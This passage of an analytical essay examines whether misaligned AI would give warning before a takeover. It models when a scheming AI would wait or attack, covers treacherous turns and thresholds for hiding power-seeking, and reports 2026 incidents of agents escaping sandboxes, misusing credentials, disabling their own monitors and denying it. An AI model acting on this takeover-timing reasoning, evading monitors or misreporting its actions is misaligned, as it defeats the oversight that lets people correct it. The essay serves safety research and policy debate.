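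This overconfidence may not last. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), models often judge their own uncertainty well after initial training on text, but lose some of that ability in the later training that turns them into assistants. Developers have good commercial reasons to fix this, since an agent is more useful if it can predict when it is likely to fail. But this would also help a misaligned system recognise when to wait, so people would get fewer warnings from failed attempts.

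### Copies that share their errors

A thousand copies of one model may all make nearly the same guess if they have the same flaws and information.

We can add this to titotal's basic model by splitting each error into a part that all the AIs share and a part of the AI's own. If a fraction r of the variance is shared, the AI's own part has a standard deviation of 2√(1 − r) years. The lowest of a thousand independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the average first attack comes after

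10 − 3.24 × 2√(1 − r) years

| Share of the variance in common | Average first attack | Chance that it is fully prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 20% | 4.2 years | practically zero |
| 77% | 6.9 years | 4% |
| 90% | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 100% | 10 years | 50% |

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects AI systems to be highly homogeneous, meaning that those in use will be copies or near relatives with the same flaws. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies, and most other organisations will pay to use it rather than train their own. Competitors who do train one will probably imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which may pass on the earlier generation's aims.

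On this view, the systems in use at any time will be either all aligned or all misaligned to about the same degree. Misaligned systems would have similar aims and could easily cooperate, so they could wait for the best moment and act together. Hubinger doesn't expect a warning shot from AI systems that deceive their developers, because the first open attack would come from all of them at once and would be hard to recover from.

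One reply is that systems built by the same method can still end up with different aims, because companies train them further on different data for different jobs. Cooperation may also be harder than Hubinger thinks. Humans are very similar and often fail to cooperate, and even identical systems could come into conflict if each wanted resources for itself. titotal adds that a minority of irrational AIs could ruin a pact among the rest, and that a coalition formed to suppress them might attract attention. But titotal imagines thousands of AIs with very different training, which Hubinger thinks we won't have.

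Hubinger expects more reckless developers to build advanced AI eventually, once it becomes cheap, but he thinks their systems will be too far behind the best ones to threaten humanity's survival. This weakness also makes those systems good candidates for a visible failure. However, their failures might come too late, when much stronger misaligned systems are already in use.

There is some evidence that different companies' models make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If AIs' errors about their chances of takeover were as correlated as these forecasting errors, the average first attack in titotal's model would still be premature,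 but it would come after 6.9 years, compared with 4.2 years for a human-like correlation of 0.2.

The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes were the same for both. As Jo (2026) explains in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, how similar models seem depends on what one expects from independent models and on which models and questions one compares. None of this directly measures whether misaligned systems would misjudge human defences in the same way.

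Homogeneity also doesn't correct an error that every system makes. If a thousand copies of a model all need ten years to succeed but believe they need only six, they will all attack four years too early. The attacks would warn people, but a thousand simultaneous attacks are harder to survive than one.

### Whether a misaligned AI can afford to wait

A cautious AI might prepare for longer than it thinks necessary. In titotal's basic model, each AI would have to add about six and a half years to its guess of the preparation time needed for the average first attack to come on time. If the AIs shared 90% of the variance in their guesses, adding two years would be enough.

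titotal doubts that every AI would be so careful. One that valued victory highly enough might attack even with a one-in-a-million chance. The models in the contract experiment were cautious, however. After some failures, many of the larger ones accepted far fewer contracts, even though the chances of success they stated had fallen only a little. If misaligned systems behaved like that, they would make fewer attempts, and the attempts they did make would be more likely to succeed.

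But waiting is also risky for a misaligned AI. People may discover its plans, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and an AI with different aims may take power first. Suppose it has a probability p₀ of succeeding now and p₁ of succeeding in a year's time, and a probability q of getting through the year with its aims intact. If it cares only about success, it should wait when

q × p₁ > p₀

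Suppose an AI's takeover attempt would have a 10% chance of success now and a 40% chance next year. If the AI has a 50% chance of lasting the year unchanged, waiting gives it a 20% chance of success overall, so it waits. If it has only a 20% chance of lasting, waiting gives it 8%, so it attacks now and fails nine times out of ten. Frequent retraining and replacement could therefore cause more of the failures that warn people. An earlier failure could have the same effect. titotal expects one exposed attack to set off others, because the remaining AIs would foresee a crackdown, which would lower their chance of lasting unchanged.

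It isn't clear how much retraining would change a scheming AI's aims. Such a system performs well in training whatever its aims are, so training would not tend to change them. But for the same reason, training would not preserve them either, and they might drift as other parts of the system change. A very capable AI might find a way to protect its aims, but unless it could do so before it was capable enough to attempt a takeover, it would still be under pressure to act early.

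Homogeneity would reduce this pressure. If developers build each model from the last one, or with its help, the replacement may have similar goals. Suppose the AI with a one-in-five chance of lasting the year values a successor's victory half as much as its own, and the successor would also have a 40% chance of winning. Waiting is then worth (20% + 80% × ½) × 40%, or 24%, compared with 10% for attacking today. An AI that trusted its successors could wait even if its developers replaced it every few months.

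The calculation leaves out the possibility of never attacking. An AI that gets some of what it wants by working for people may prefer that to a 10% chance of victory. It might also bargain openly, which would reveal its aims without an attack. Some systems may handle this decision badly. Developers train AI to plan well in ordinary work, which gives it little practice weighing its present aims against those of a future version of itself.

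### Fast progress and Soares's narrow band

Failed attempts help only if enough time passes between the first systems that try to seize power and the first that could succeed. titotal accepts that an extremely rapid jump in capability would defeat the argument, because an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone saw it fail. But titotal thinks this is very unlikely, and adds that weaker systems might still attack before the jump began.

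Progress doesn't have to be that fast to reduce the chance of a visible failure. If developers release fifty misaligned systems during the interval, and each has a 2% chance of failing visibly, the chance of at least one visible failure is 64%. If the interval is a tenth as long and includes only five releases, the chance falls to 10%.

The interval would be short if Nate Soares is right, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), that very few levels of capability would let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage without also letting it kill everyone. An AI whose failure was large enough to alarm people but small enough to correct would have to fall within this narrow band. He thinks that better thinking sharply changes what a mind can achieve. He expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with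 a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Similarly, someone who is 90% of the way to understanding how to build microscopic machines can't build machines that do 90% of the job. Steady progress in AI might therefore pass through the band in a weekend.

Carlsmith was sympathetic to the objection and said he was thinking of revising his probability for premise 5, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers practically everyone, because this might often happen in worlds with a trillion dollars of damage. He was less convinced that technologies generally work either completely or not at all, since the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and it took time to develop ones that could cross the Atlantic. Soares agreed that a partly finished design could do impressive things, but not that it could do most of what the finished one would. Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds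 more persuasive, and thought that a model ten times larger than its predecessor might be much more capable.

Carlsmith also described a hypothetical failure that he thought would change people's minds. A rogue AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and humanity stops it only by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. Soares accepted that this might have an effect but predicted that it wouldn't happen, because an AI would need just the right capabilities to do that much harm and no more. He gave premise 5 a probability of 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. If Soares is right, an AI that has done a trillion dollars of damage is usually about to win, so the damage comes too late to be a warning.

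His objection is weaker if smaller failures can alarm people. The trillion dollars comes from Carlsmith's fourth premise, and titotal thinks that an AI deliberately killing a few people could provoke a strong reaction. Smaller failures also seem much more likely. One of Hubinger's critics assumed that progress would be gradual and that misalignment would still be unsolved when such systems were in wide use. On those assumptions, the critic gave a 20% chance that an AI would try and fail to take over the world, a 60% chance that one would do major damage, such as secretly blowing up a building, and a 90% chance that one would commit an offence like embezzling a company's money. Someone who thinks an embezzlement would make governments act can accept Soares's narrow band and still expect a useful warning.

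## Power-seeking that shows before it can succeed

An AI may show signs of power-seeking long before it could take over. It might lie about its work, use a password nobody gave it, or interfere with an attempt to shut it down. Such acts also help with ordinary aims, so an AI may commit them without planning to defeat humanity. People who notice them can correct the system while it is still weak.

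Small acts of this kind are more specific warnings than accidents like the drone's attack on the paintball club, because they are evidence about power-seeking itself.

### Three thresholds

Imagine a series of misaligned AI systems, each more capable than the last. What people see depends on the order of three levels of capability. (The letters stand for levels here, not for events as in the earlier formulas.)

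- At A, the systems start to seek power.
- At H, they can reliably hide that they do.
- At W, they could win a contest with humanity.

Useful signs appear only above A and below both H and W. If capability grows by v points a year, they last for

(min(H, W) − A) / v years

and they never appear if this is zero or negative. Suppose A is 30 on some invented scale, H is 50 and W is 80, and capability grows by ten points a year. People see signs for two years and then good behaviour for three, after which the systems can win. If capability grows by 40 points a year, there are six months of signs and nine months of good behaviour.

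| Order of the thresholds | What people see |
|---|---|
| A, then W, with H later or never | Signs until the systems can win |
| A, then H, then W | Signs for a while, then good behaviour |
| H at or before A, then W | Good behaviour until the systems can win |
| W at or before A | Good behaviour, with nothing yet to hide |

If A comes well before H, people have time to collect evidence. If H comes between A and W, evidence stops appearing while the danger grows, which can look exactly as if the problem had been fixed.

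H depends on the people watching as well as on the AI. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) point out in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* that a clumsy deceiver can succeed, or a skilled one fail, depending on how hard people try to catch it. Better monitoring therefore raises H even if the AI stays the same.

H may also differ between kinds of inspection. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers audits before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigations after something has gone wrong. A system that can behave well throughout an audit might still leave traces that an investigator would find months later.

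### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how an AI's good behaviour could mislead people. Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in an isolated environment, and its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent. When they release it, it turns against them.

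Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The people in his story correctly believe that intelligence prevents errors of judgement, but they mistakenly treat the falling accident rate as evidence about what the AI wants.

Baum and colleagues coined the term "sordid stumble" for the opposite view, which they found in the work of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. On this view, an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can deceive people about them, so A comes before H. Goertzel had remarked that a web of lies quickly becomes complicated to maintain.

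They considered the stumble much more plausible than the treacherous turn, weighting them 90% and 10%. One of their reasons, which no longer holds, was that the AI of 2017 could learn to recognise faces but was nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. They also expected bad behaviour to appear well before successful deception, early enough for people to contain it, and this expectation has held up better.

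The choice makes little difference in their model. They put the chance that containment fails at 60% if Bostrom is right and 50% if Goertzel is, because they thought containment also depended on other things, such as how fast an AI improves. With their other figures, the risk of catastrophe is about 25%, and becoming certain of a treacherous turn would raise it only to about 30%. They offered these numbers as illustrations and had little confidence in them. If people would usually act on early signs, the two containment figures should be much further apart.

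Goertzel's own argument also differs somewhat from the sordid stumble. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he considers a system that people consistently teach human values as it grows from below human intelligence to the human level. If it has little computing power to spare, he thinks it will probably come to hold those values, because holding them is simpler than faking them. He compares the system to people who live in a foreign culture and often end up adopting its customs sincerely. In the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he admits that the thesis is far from proven.

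If he is right, misaligned AI will be rare, but the misaligned systems that do exist won't necessarily reveal their misalignment. His condition about computing power also may not hold, since many current models can do a lot of extra reasoning before they answer.

A treacherous AI also may not need to maintain a complicated set of lies. Someone who invents a false past has to keep the details consistent, but a system that does its job well and never mentions what it would do with more power has little to keep track of. In the debate over Hubinger's prediction that deceptive AI would give no warning, one of his defenders compared such systems to sailors planning a mutiny, who say nothing until they are strong enough to win. Even if their strength and discontent grow gradually, the mutiny may still surprise the captain.

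Some treacherous turns would involve no deception beforehand, so there would be no hidden plan to discover. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and make money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to realise it could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If by then it is too strong for anyone to stop, W has come before A.

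LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* gives a more ordinary reason for A to come late. A weak agent may get more of what it wants by trading with others than by fighting them. Carlsmith similarly notes that less capable systems have stronger reasons to cooperate and to make do with the power people give them.

Even a visible failure can mislead developers. Bostrom suggests that an AI might expect its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could then deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would think they had learned something and trust its successor more.

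### Abilities that grow at different rates

The thresholds can change independently. Hubinger's defender distinguished skill at taking over the world, skill at deception, and skill at judging whether a takeover would work. If deception and judgement develop first, an AI will know not to try until a takeover is likely to work, so its first attempt will probably succeed. This can happen without a sudden jump in capability.

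Small acts require judgement too, because the AI has to know which lies and thefts people would notice. H is therefore the point at which the AI can both deceive people and tell whether a particular deception will work. A system that lies convincingly but overrates itself will still get caught. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in language models should delay H, and developers who correct it will make H come sooner.

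The critic arguing with Hubinger's defender accepted that there might never be a failed attempt to take over the world, but didn't think this mattered much, because smaller warnings were so likely. The critic gave a 95% chance to minor deceptions that would make people trust AI companies somewhat less, such as a cleaning robot sweeping dust under the rug while knowing that its owner would disapprove. The defender agreed that minor warnings were likely but doubted that they would make institutions much more careful.

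Carlsmith raises a more serious problem in a footnote. To want power in the real world, an AI has to understand what power would let it do. That may take much the same understanding as seeing what would happen if people caught it, and how to avoid that. A and H could then be close together, so the period of open power-seeking could be very short or never happen, even if AI as a whole improves gradually.

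However, someone can know that getting caught would be bad and still be unable to avoid it. Children learn early that lying can be useful and that their parents punish it, but adults still catch them for years. Carlsmith himself expects crude systems to produce similarly crude lies, but he adds that spotting a child's lies is poor preparation for dealing with adults much cleverer than oneself.

Hiding also has to be extremely reliable. If a million copies of a model are running and each has a one in 100,000 chance of visibly slipping each day, there will be about ten slips a day. A model that still makes mistakes in its ordinary work would have to make almost none when hiding its aims. This is a strong reason to expect A well before H.

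But an AI can avoid most slips by not attempting anything suspicious, which is easier than lying well. People may also dismiss an isolated slip as a bug.

The most worrying signs are likely to come late, because a system can't scheme without a fairly good understanding of itself, of people, and of the difference between testing and real use. Carlsmith points out that weaker systems can't show signs of scheming. People would therefore have to study it in systems only slightly below H, and they would catch the systems worst at hiding it, which may differ in important ways from those they missed.

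### Misbehaviour that people saw in 2026

Signs of power-seeking were plentiful in 2026, many of them from OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In August the company published a report on agents that had broken into its systems during internal tests. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), some escaped restricted test environments, worked with other agents and tampered with company systems, and some tried to conceal what they had done. The misbehaviour culminated in a July breach of Hugging Face, an open-source software platform.

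In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). They involved unreleased models during training and evaluation. The models' misbehaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). OpenAI disclosed four more cases on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

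A few days later, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

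OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and could not tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade oversight. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. If the alerts went out through that app, the agent may have switched them off because it took this instruction too literally. The other agent's denial is harder to explain as obedience, although that agent could have been wrong about what it had done.

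Misusing credentials and breaking out of test environments fit the definition of power-seeking more clearly, even if the agents did these things only to finish their tasks. These incidents are good evidence that such behaviour begins far below W. They also suggest that the agents had not reached H, at least for the acts that people discovered.

Other developers' models behave in similar ways. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (reports on a model's abilities and safety). It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and its authors believe most of the incidents occurred in real use. AISI describes a model taking a cybersecurity test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.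 This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

However, detection was often slow. OpenAI rated two of the four October cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. A four-month delay matters little if signs last two years, but it leaves only two months to respond if they last six months.

The public also sees only part of what developers see. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum, dating back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company had chosen not to disclose this because the activity resembled incidents it had already shared. The number of published cases therefore depends on how hard developers look and what they decide to publish, so a change in that number is weak evidence of whether agents are becoming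 more inclined to misbehave.

### Evidence that the window is narrowing

Other findings suggest that models are getting closer to H. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to notice a bad intention before the model acts on it, and the institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace it. Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older models did.

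The researchers asked for the concealment in these tests, so the results show what models can do rather than what they are inclined to do, and are evidence about H, not A. Nobody asked the agents in OpenAI's incidents to misbehave, so those incidents are evidence about A. Together, the tests and incidents are consistent with our having already passed A and getting closer to H, though evading a weak monitor in a simulation is much easier than reliably deceiving a whole company.

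Some models also seem to know when people are testing them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of this than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of the model reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but that count doesn't show whether the model really improved or only behaved better because it recognised the simulation.

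Awareness of a test makes the test less informative, because honest and dishonest employees alike would be expected to behave well in front of an inspector. It isn't proof of bad intentions, since an honest employee may also notice the inspector and take extra care.

A system can behave differently in a test without understanding the test. Carlsmith describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from replicating too quickly. Ofria measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they were in the test. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved another way to pass it some of the time. The organisms didn't plan this behaviour. It evolved because the test removed only the fast replicators it could detect.

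### What good behaviour proves

Seeing no misbehaviour is more reassuring if a system is between A and H than if it is below A or above H. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model passes a test without any suspicious behaviour 90% of the time, since even aligned models make odd mistakes. A misaligned model passes only 10% of the time if it is between A and H, but 90% of the time if it is below A or above H.

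| Where the model stands | Chance that it is misaligned after passing |
|---|---|
| Below A | 50% |
| Between A and H | 10% |
| Above H | 50% |
| Equally likely to be between A and H or above H | 36% |

Between A and H, passing is strong evidence of alignment. Above H it is worth nothing, because aligned and misaligned models pass equally often.

In the last row, the testers don't know whether the model has reached H, and more tests help only up to a point. If the model keeps passing, they can eventually rule out that it is misaligned and unable to hide it. But the chance that it is misaligned never falls below one third, because a misaligned model that is good at hiding would also pass every test. To learn more, they would have to find out whether the model can hide misalignment. This is a good reason to run tests like the institute's, in which researchers tell a model to conceal something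 and see whether they can catch it.

The same reasoning applies when signs appear and then stop. Suppose an early model steals credentials, its developers change the training, and the next model doesn't steal any. If the new model is still below H, the change probably worked. If it is above H, its good behaviour isn't evidence either way. Carlsmith warns that more capable systems will show fewer such signs whether or not their alignment has improved, and that people may wrongly blame the earlier problems on a lack of intelligence.

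Measuring how often a monitor misses misbehaviour is useful but has a similar weakness. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and treats its counts as lower bounds. That check can reveal cheating that people recognise and the monitor misses, but not how much cheating both miss, which is the kind that would become more common as models approached H.

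A long record of good behaviour in real use is better evidence than a test if the system had chances to gain from misbehaving. But Carlsmith notes that a scheming system might behave well until long after deployment and misbehave only once circumstances changed, for instance after other misaligned systems had thrown society into disorder.

If W comes before A, even a perfect lie detector would find no deception. The AI that wants to please its sponsor is sincere until it thinks of the electrodes. Its developers would need to predict what it would do with options it does not yet have to see the danger in advance.

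## Whether warnings lead to an adequate response in time

A visible failure makes a takeover less likely only if people notice it, recognise misalignment as the cause, act on what they have learned, and find a fix that addresses the cause. Suppose an agent steals a password. Its developer may never find out, or may blame a badly worded instruction. A developer who does blame the model may release it anyway because a competitor is about to release something similar, or may retrain it in a way that only teaches it to steal less conspicuously.

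Failures can rarely lead to an adequate response even when each step toward one is fairly reliable. For example, if people notice 90% of failures, correctly blame misalignment for 60% of those, act on 60% of those, and find a lasting fix in 40% of the cases where they act, only about 13% of failures lead to an adequate response.

Repeated warnings make an adequate response more likely. With five independent warnings, the chance that at least one leads to an adequate response is 50%. But some obstacles stay the same from one warning to the next. If the 40% is the chance that anyone could find a lasting fix at all, five warnings give only a 34% chance of an adequate response, and no number of warnings could raise it above 40%.

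These figures are invented, and multiplying them can mislead in the way Silver's estimate of Trump's chances did.

### Garfinkel's argument and Carlsmith's replies

In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people would probably notice a serious safety problem well before it became catastrophic. He described AI taking over tasks year by year as individual systems slowly become more general and more independent, whereas classic arguments about AI risk often imagine one system leaping far ahead of everything around it. On this gradual path, the economy and the political system would be full of other very capable systems by the time one system could do everything a person can. Any fundamental flaw in the way developers made them should already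 have caused smaller failures.

Garfinkel also expected people to respond. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he said they would "hopefully" not "plough ahead creating systems that keep failing". This is a separate assumption, because gradual progress gives people time to act but doesn't ensure that they will. Garfinkel recognized this and named climate change as a problem that people saw coming and still haven't handled well, though he thought they were much better off than if they had woken up one day to a different climate.

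The incidents of 2026 support the first part of his argument, since people caught agents breaking into systems long before any could take over.

Carlsmith thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on such warnings, even if progress is gradual. More capable systems may hide their power-seeking, he points out, and warnings may bring more attention to alignment without producing a solution, especially if the problem is hard. He also expects some developers to continue even when everyone knows that existing methods are inadequate. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept it for profit, power or an advantage over competitors. He suggests that at some point practically every cautious developer may know that certain systems are prone to seek power, but other people will use them anyway. This would put pressure on the cautious developers to do the same.

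This problem is more serious when more developers have to hold back. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers but only 35% with ten.

Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of a warning that wasn't enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later emissions were still making the problem worse. He accepts that AI could differ in important ways, since its harms might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused them. An anonymous reviewer of his report found the comparison misleading because far more people and organisations can emit carbon than can build advanced AI. This objection is good as long as training the best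 systems remains expensive, but it weakens as more developers catch up.

Nuclear power is a more hopeful comparison. High-profile accidents contributed to large reductions in its use in countries such as the United States, even though it was useful and profitable. Carlsmith adds that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021 than did, and that people have mostly avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. He thinks sufficiently frightening AI failures could also lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, including bans that seem out of the question today.

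But Carlsmith also thinks the retreat from nuclear power probably did more harm than good. If so, the accidents show that people can respond strongly to a frightening failure without responding well. Nuclear plants were also easier to give up, because countries could burn coal or gas instead. A developer that gives up its most capable AI has no such replacement, and may expect a rival to take its customers.

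### Do near misses make people more careful?

Most warnings about AI so far have been near misses, in which something went wrong but did little damage. In experiments, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often become less careful after a near miss.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented a failure. The participants included students, NASA employees and NASA contractors. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. The ratings therefore gave the manager no more reason to change after a near miss than after a success.

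In a further experiment, described in Dillon and Tinsley's *Electronic Companion* (2008), two groups saw data about failures, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The people who read about near misses tended to choose the riskier option and felt safer, even though they had more reason to know that things could go wrong.

The results suggest that the same probability of failure felt less threatening to these people, who hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of it. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people calculate a probability by following rules but sense danger by association, and that a near miss becomes associated with a good outcome. If that is right, giving officials accurate figures about the chance of an AI disaster may not be enough, since they could accept the figures and still feel reassured because the last few incidents turned out fine.

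Some reassurance after a near miss can be reasonable, because avoiding disaster is evidence that the safeguards work, but the near miss itself is evidence against them. Suppose a company's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. In a given year, an agent escapes from weak safeguards 80% of the time and from strong ones 20% of the time. An escape leads to disaster half the time if the safeguards are weak and 1% of the time if they are strong. After an escape that doesn't lead to disaster, the estimated chance that the safeguards are weak should rise from 50% to 67%. Someone who considered only that disaster was avoided, and ignored the escape itself, would lower it to 34%.

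The response to a near miss also depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why people are often unprepared for recurring hazards such as hurricanes. According to the summary in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks. People who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened can be more alarmed by it.

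Outside the laboratory, a near miss doesn't always make people complacent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research on two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina, and Fran followed later that year. The researchers found no sign that the false alarm over Bertha had made people less willing to evacuate for Fran.

Both interpretations appeared in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, stressed that the agents had not accessed any nonpublic information. That was accurate and relevant, but it was about a disaster that had not occurred. OpenAI, by contrast, considered the incidents worrying enough to warn the agencies.

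A misaligned AI that fails this year may have a more capable successor next year, whereas a hurricane that misses does not make the next one stronger. People therefore have less reason to be reassured by a harmless AI incident than the participants in the experiments had. However, AI companies employ people to investigate incidents, and they may judge a near miss more carefully than someone reading about it for a few minutes.

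### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice interrupted its work in 2026 after its agents misbehaved. After the July breach of Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and announced this on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its largest planned training run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to look for evidence of alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs also had to wait until the company had moved them to more secure environments.

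The company also expanded its monitoring. Automated classifiers now inspect a model's activity at each fragment of text it produces, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Under the new rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying event, and must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring has a compute overhead of 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

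On 20 September another agent escaped. It was learning to search for information and was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. After failing to open a search engine directly, it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

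OpenAI stopped the run. From 25 September until 1 October, it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had argued the run was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a warning leading to action, because OpenAI named the escape as its reason for acting. OpenAI also treated the model's behaviour, and not just the faulty filter, as part of the problem. Its training already penalised escapes of this kind, but the agent had escaped anyway, so the company abandoned the run and planned a new one with more measures to improve alignment.

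Some of the changes outlasted the pause. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes frontier training without live internet access, strong models that continually test the containment, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. The company separately shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests.

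It is too early to say whether the new training addresses the cause. The two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring did so on 3 and 6 October, within a week of the end of the pause. They must have been running models trained earlier, so their behaviour isn't evidence that the new measures failed. But it shows that stopping training doesn't change the models already in use.

The August measures also had causes other than misalignment. The title of OpenAI's statement suggests that the company was worried about models becoming very good at hacking. Such a model is dangerous to train on an insecure network even if it is aligned, because someone could steal or misuse it. OpenAI might have tightened its security around that time even if no agents had gone rogue, although perhaps less quickly.

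Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, responded differently. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, it pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, The Next Web reports. But after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got out of test environments run by other organisations. According to 北京商报, the models reached real outside services, and in one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

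The test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake. This makes the cause harder to establish, because a model that thinks it is attacking a simulated target may be doing what its testers asked. Anthropic nevertheless moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Garfinkel was therefore partly right about developers continuing their work, since both companies slowed some of it after failures but neither stopped developing more capable systems.

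### How governments responded

Governments can't respond to failures they don't know about. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of this until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He avoided the usual mistake about near misses by treating the breach as serious without exaggerating the damage. The breach led Australia to plan stricter rules, but the government could not start work on a response until three months after it happened.

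The American cases also became public late. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes incidents from the summer that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. At the Department of Education, OpenAI's agents found developer keys and used them to access government data, though they collected only information that was already public. Agents using the Securities and Exchange Commission's website copied public information and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to.

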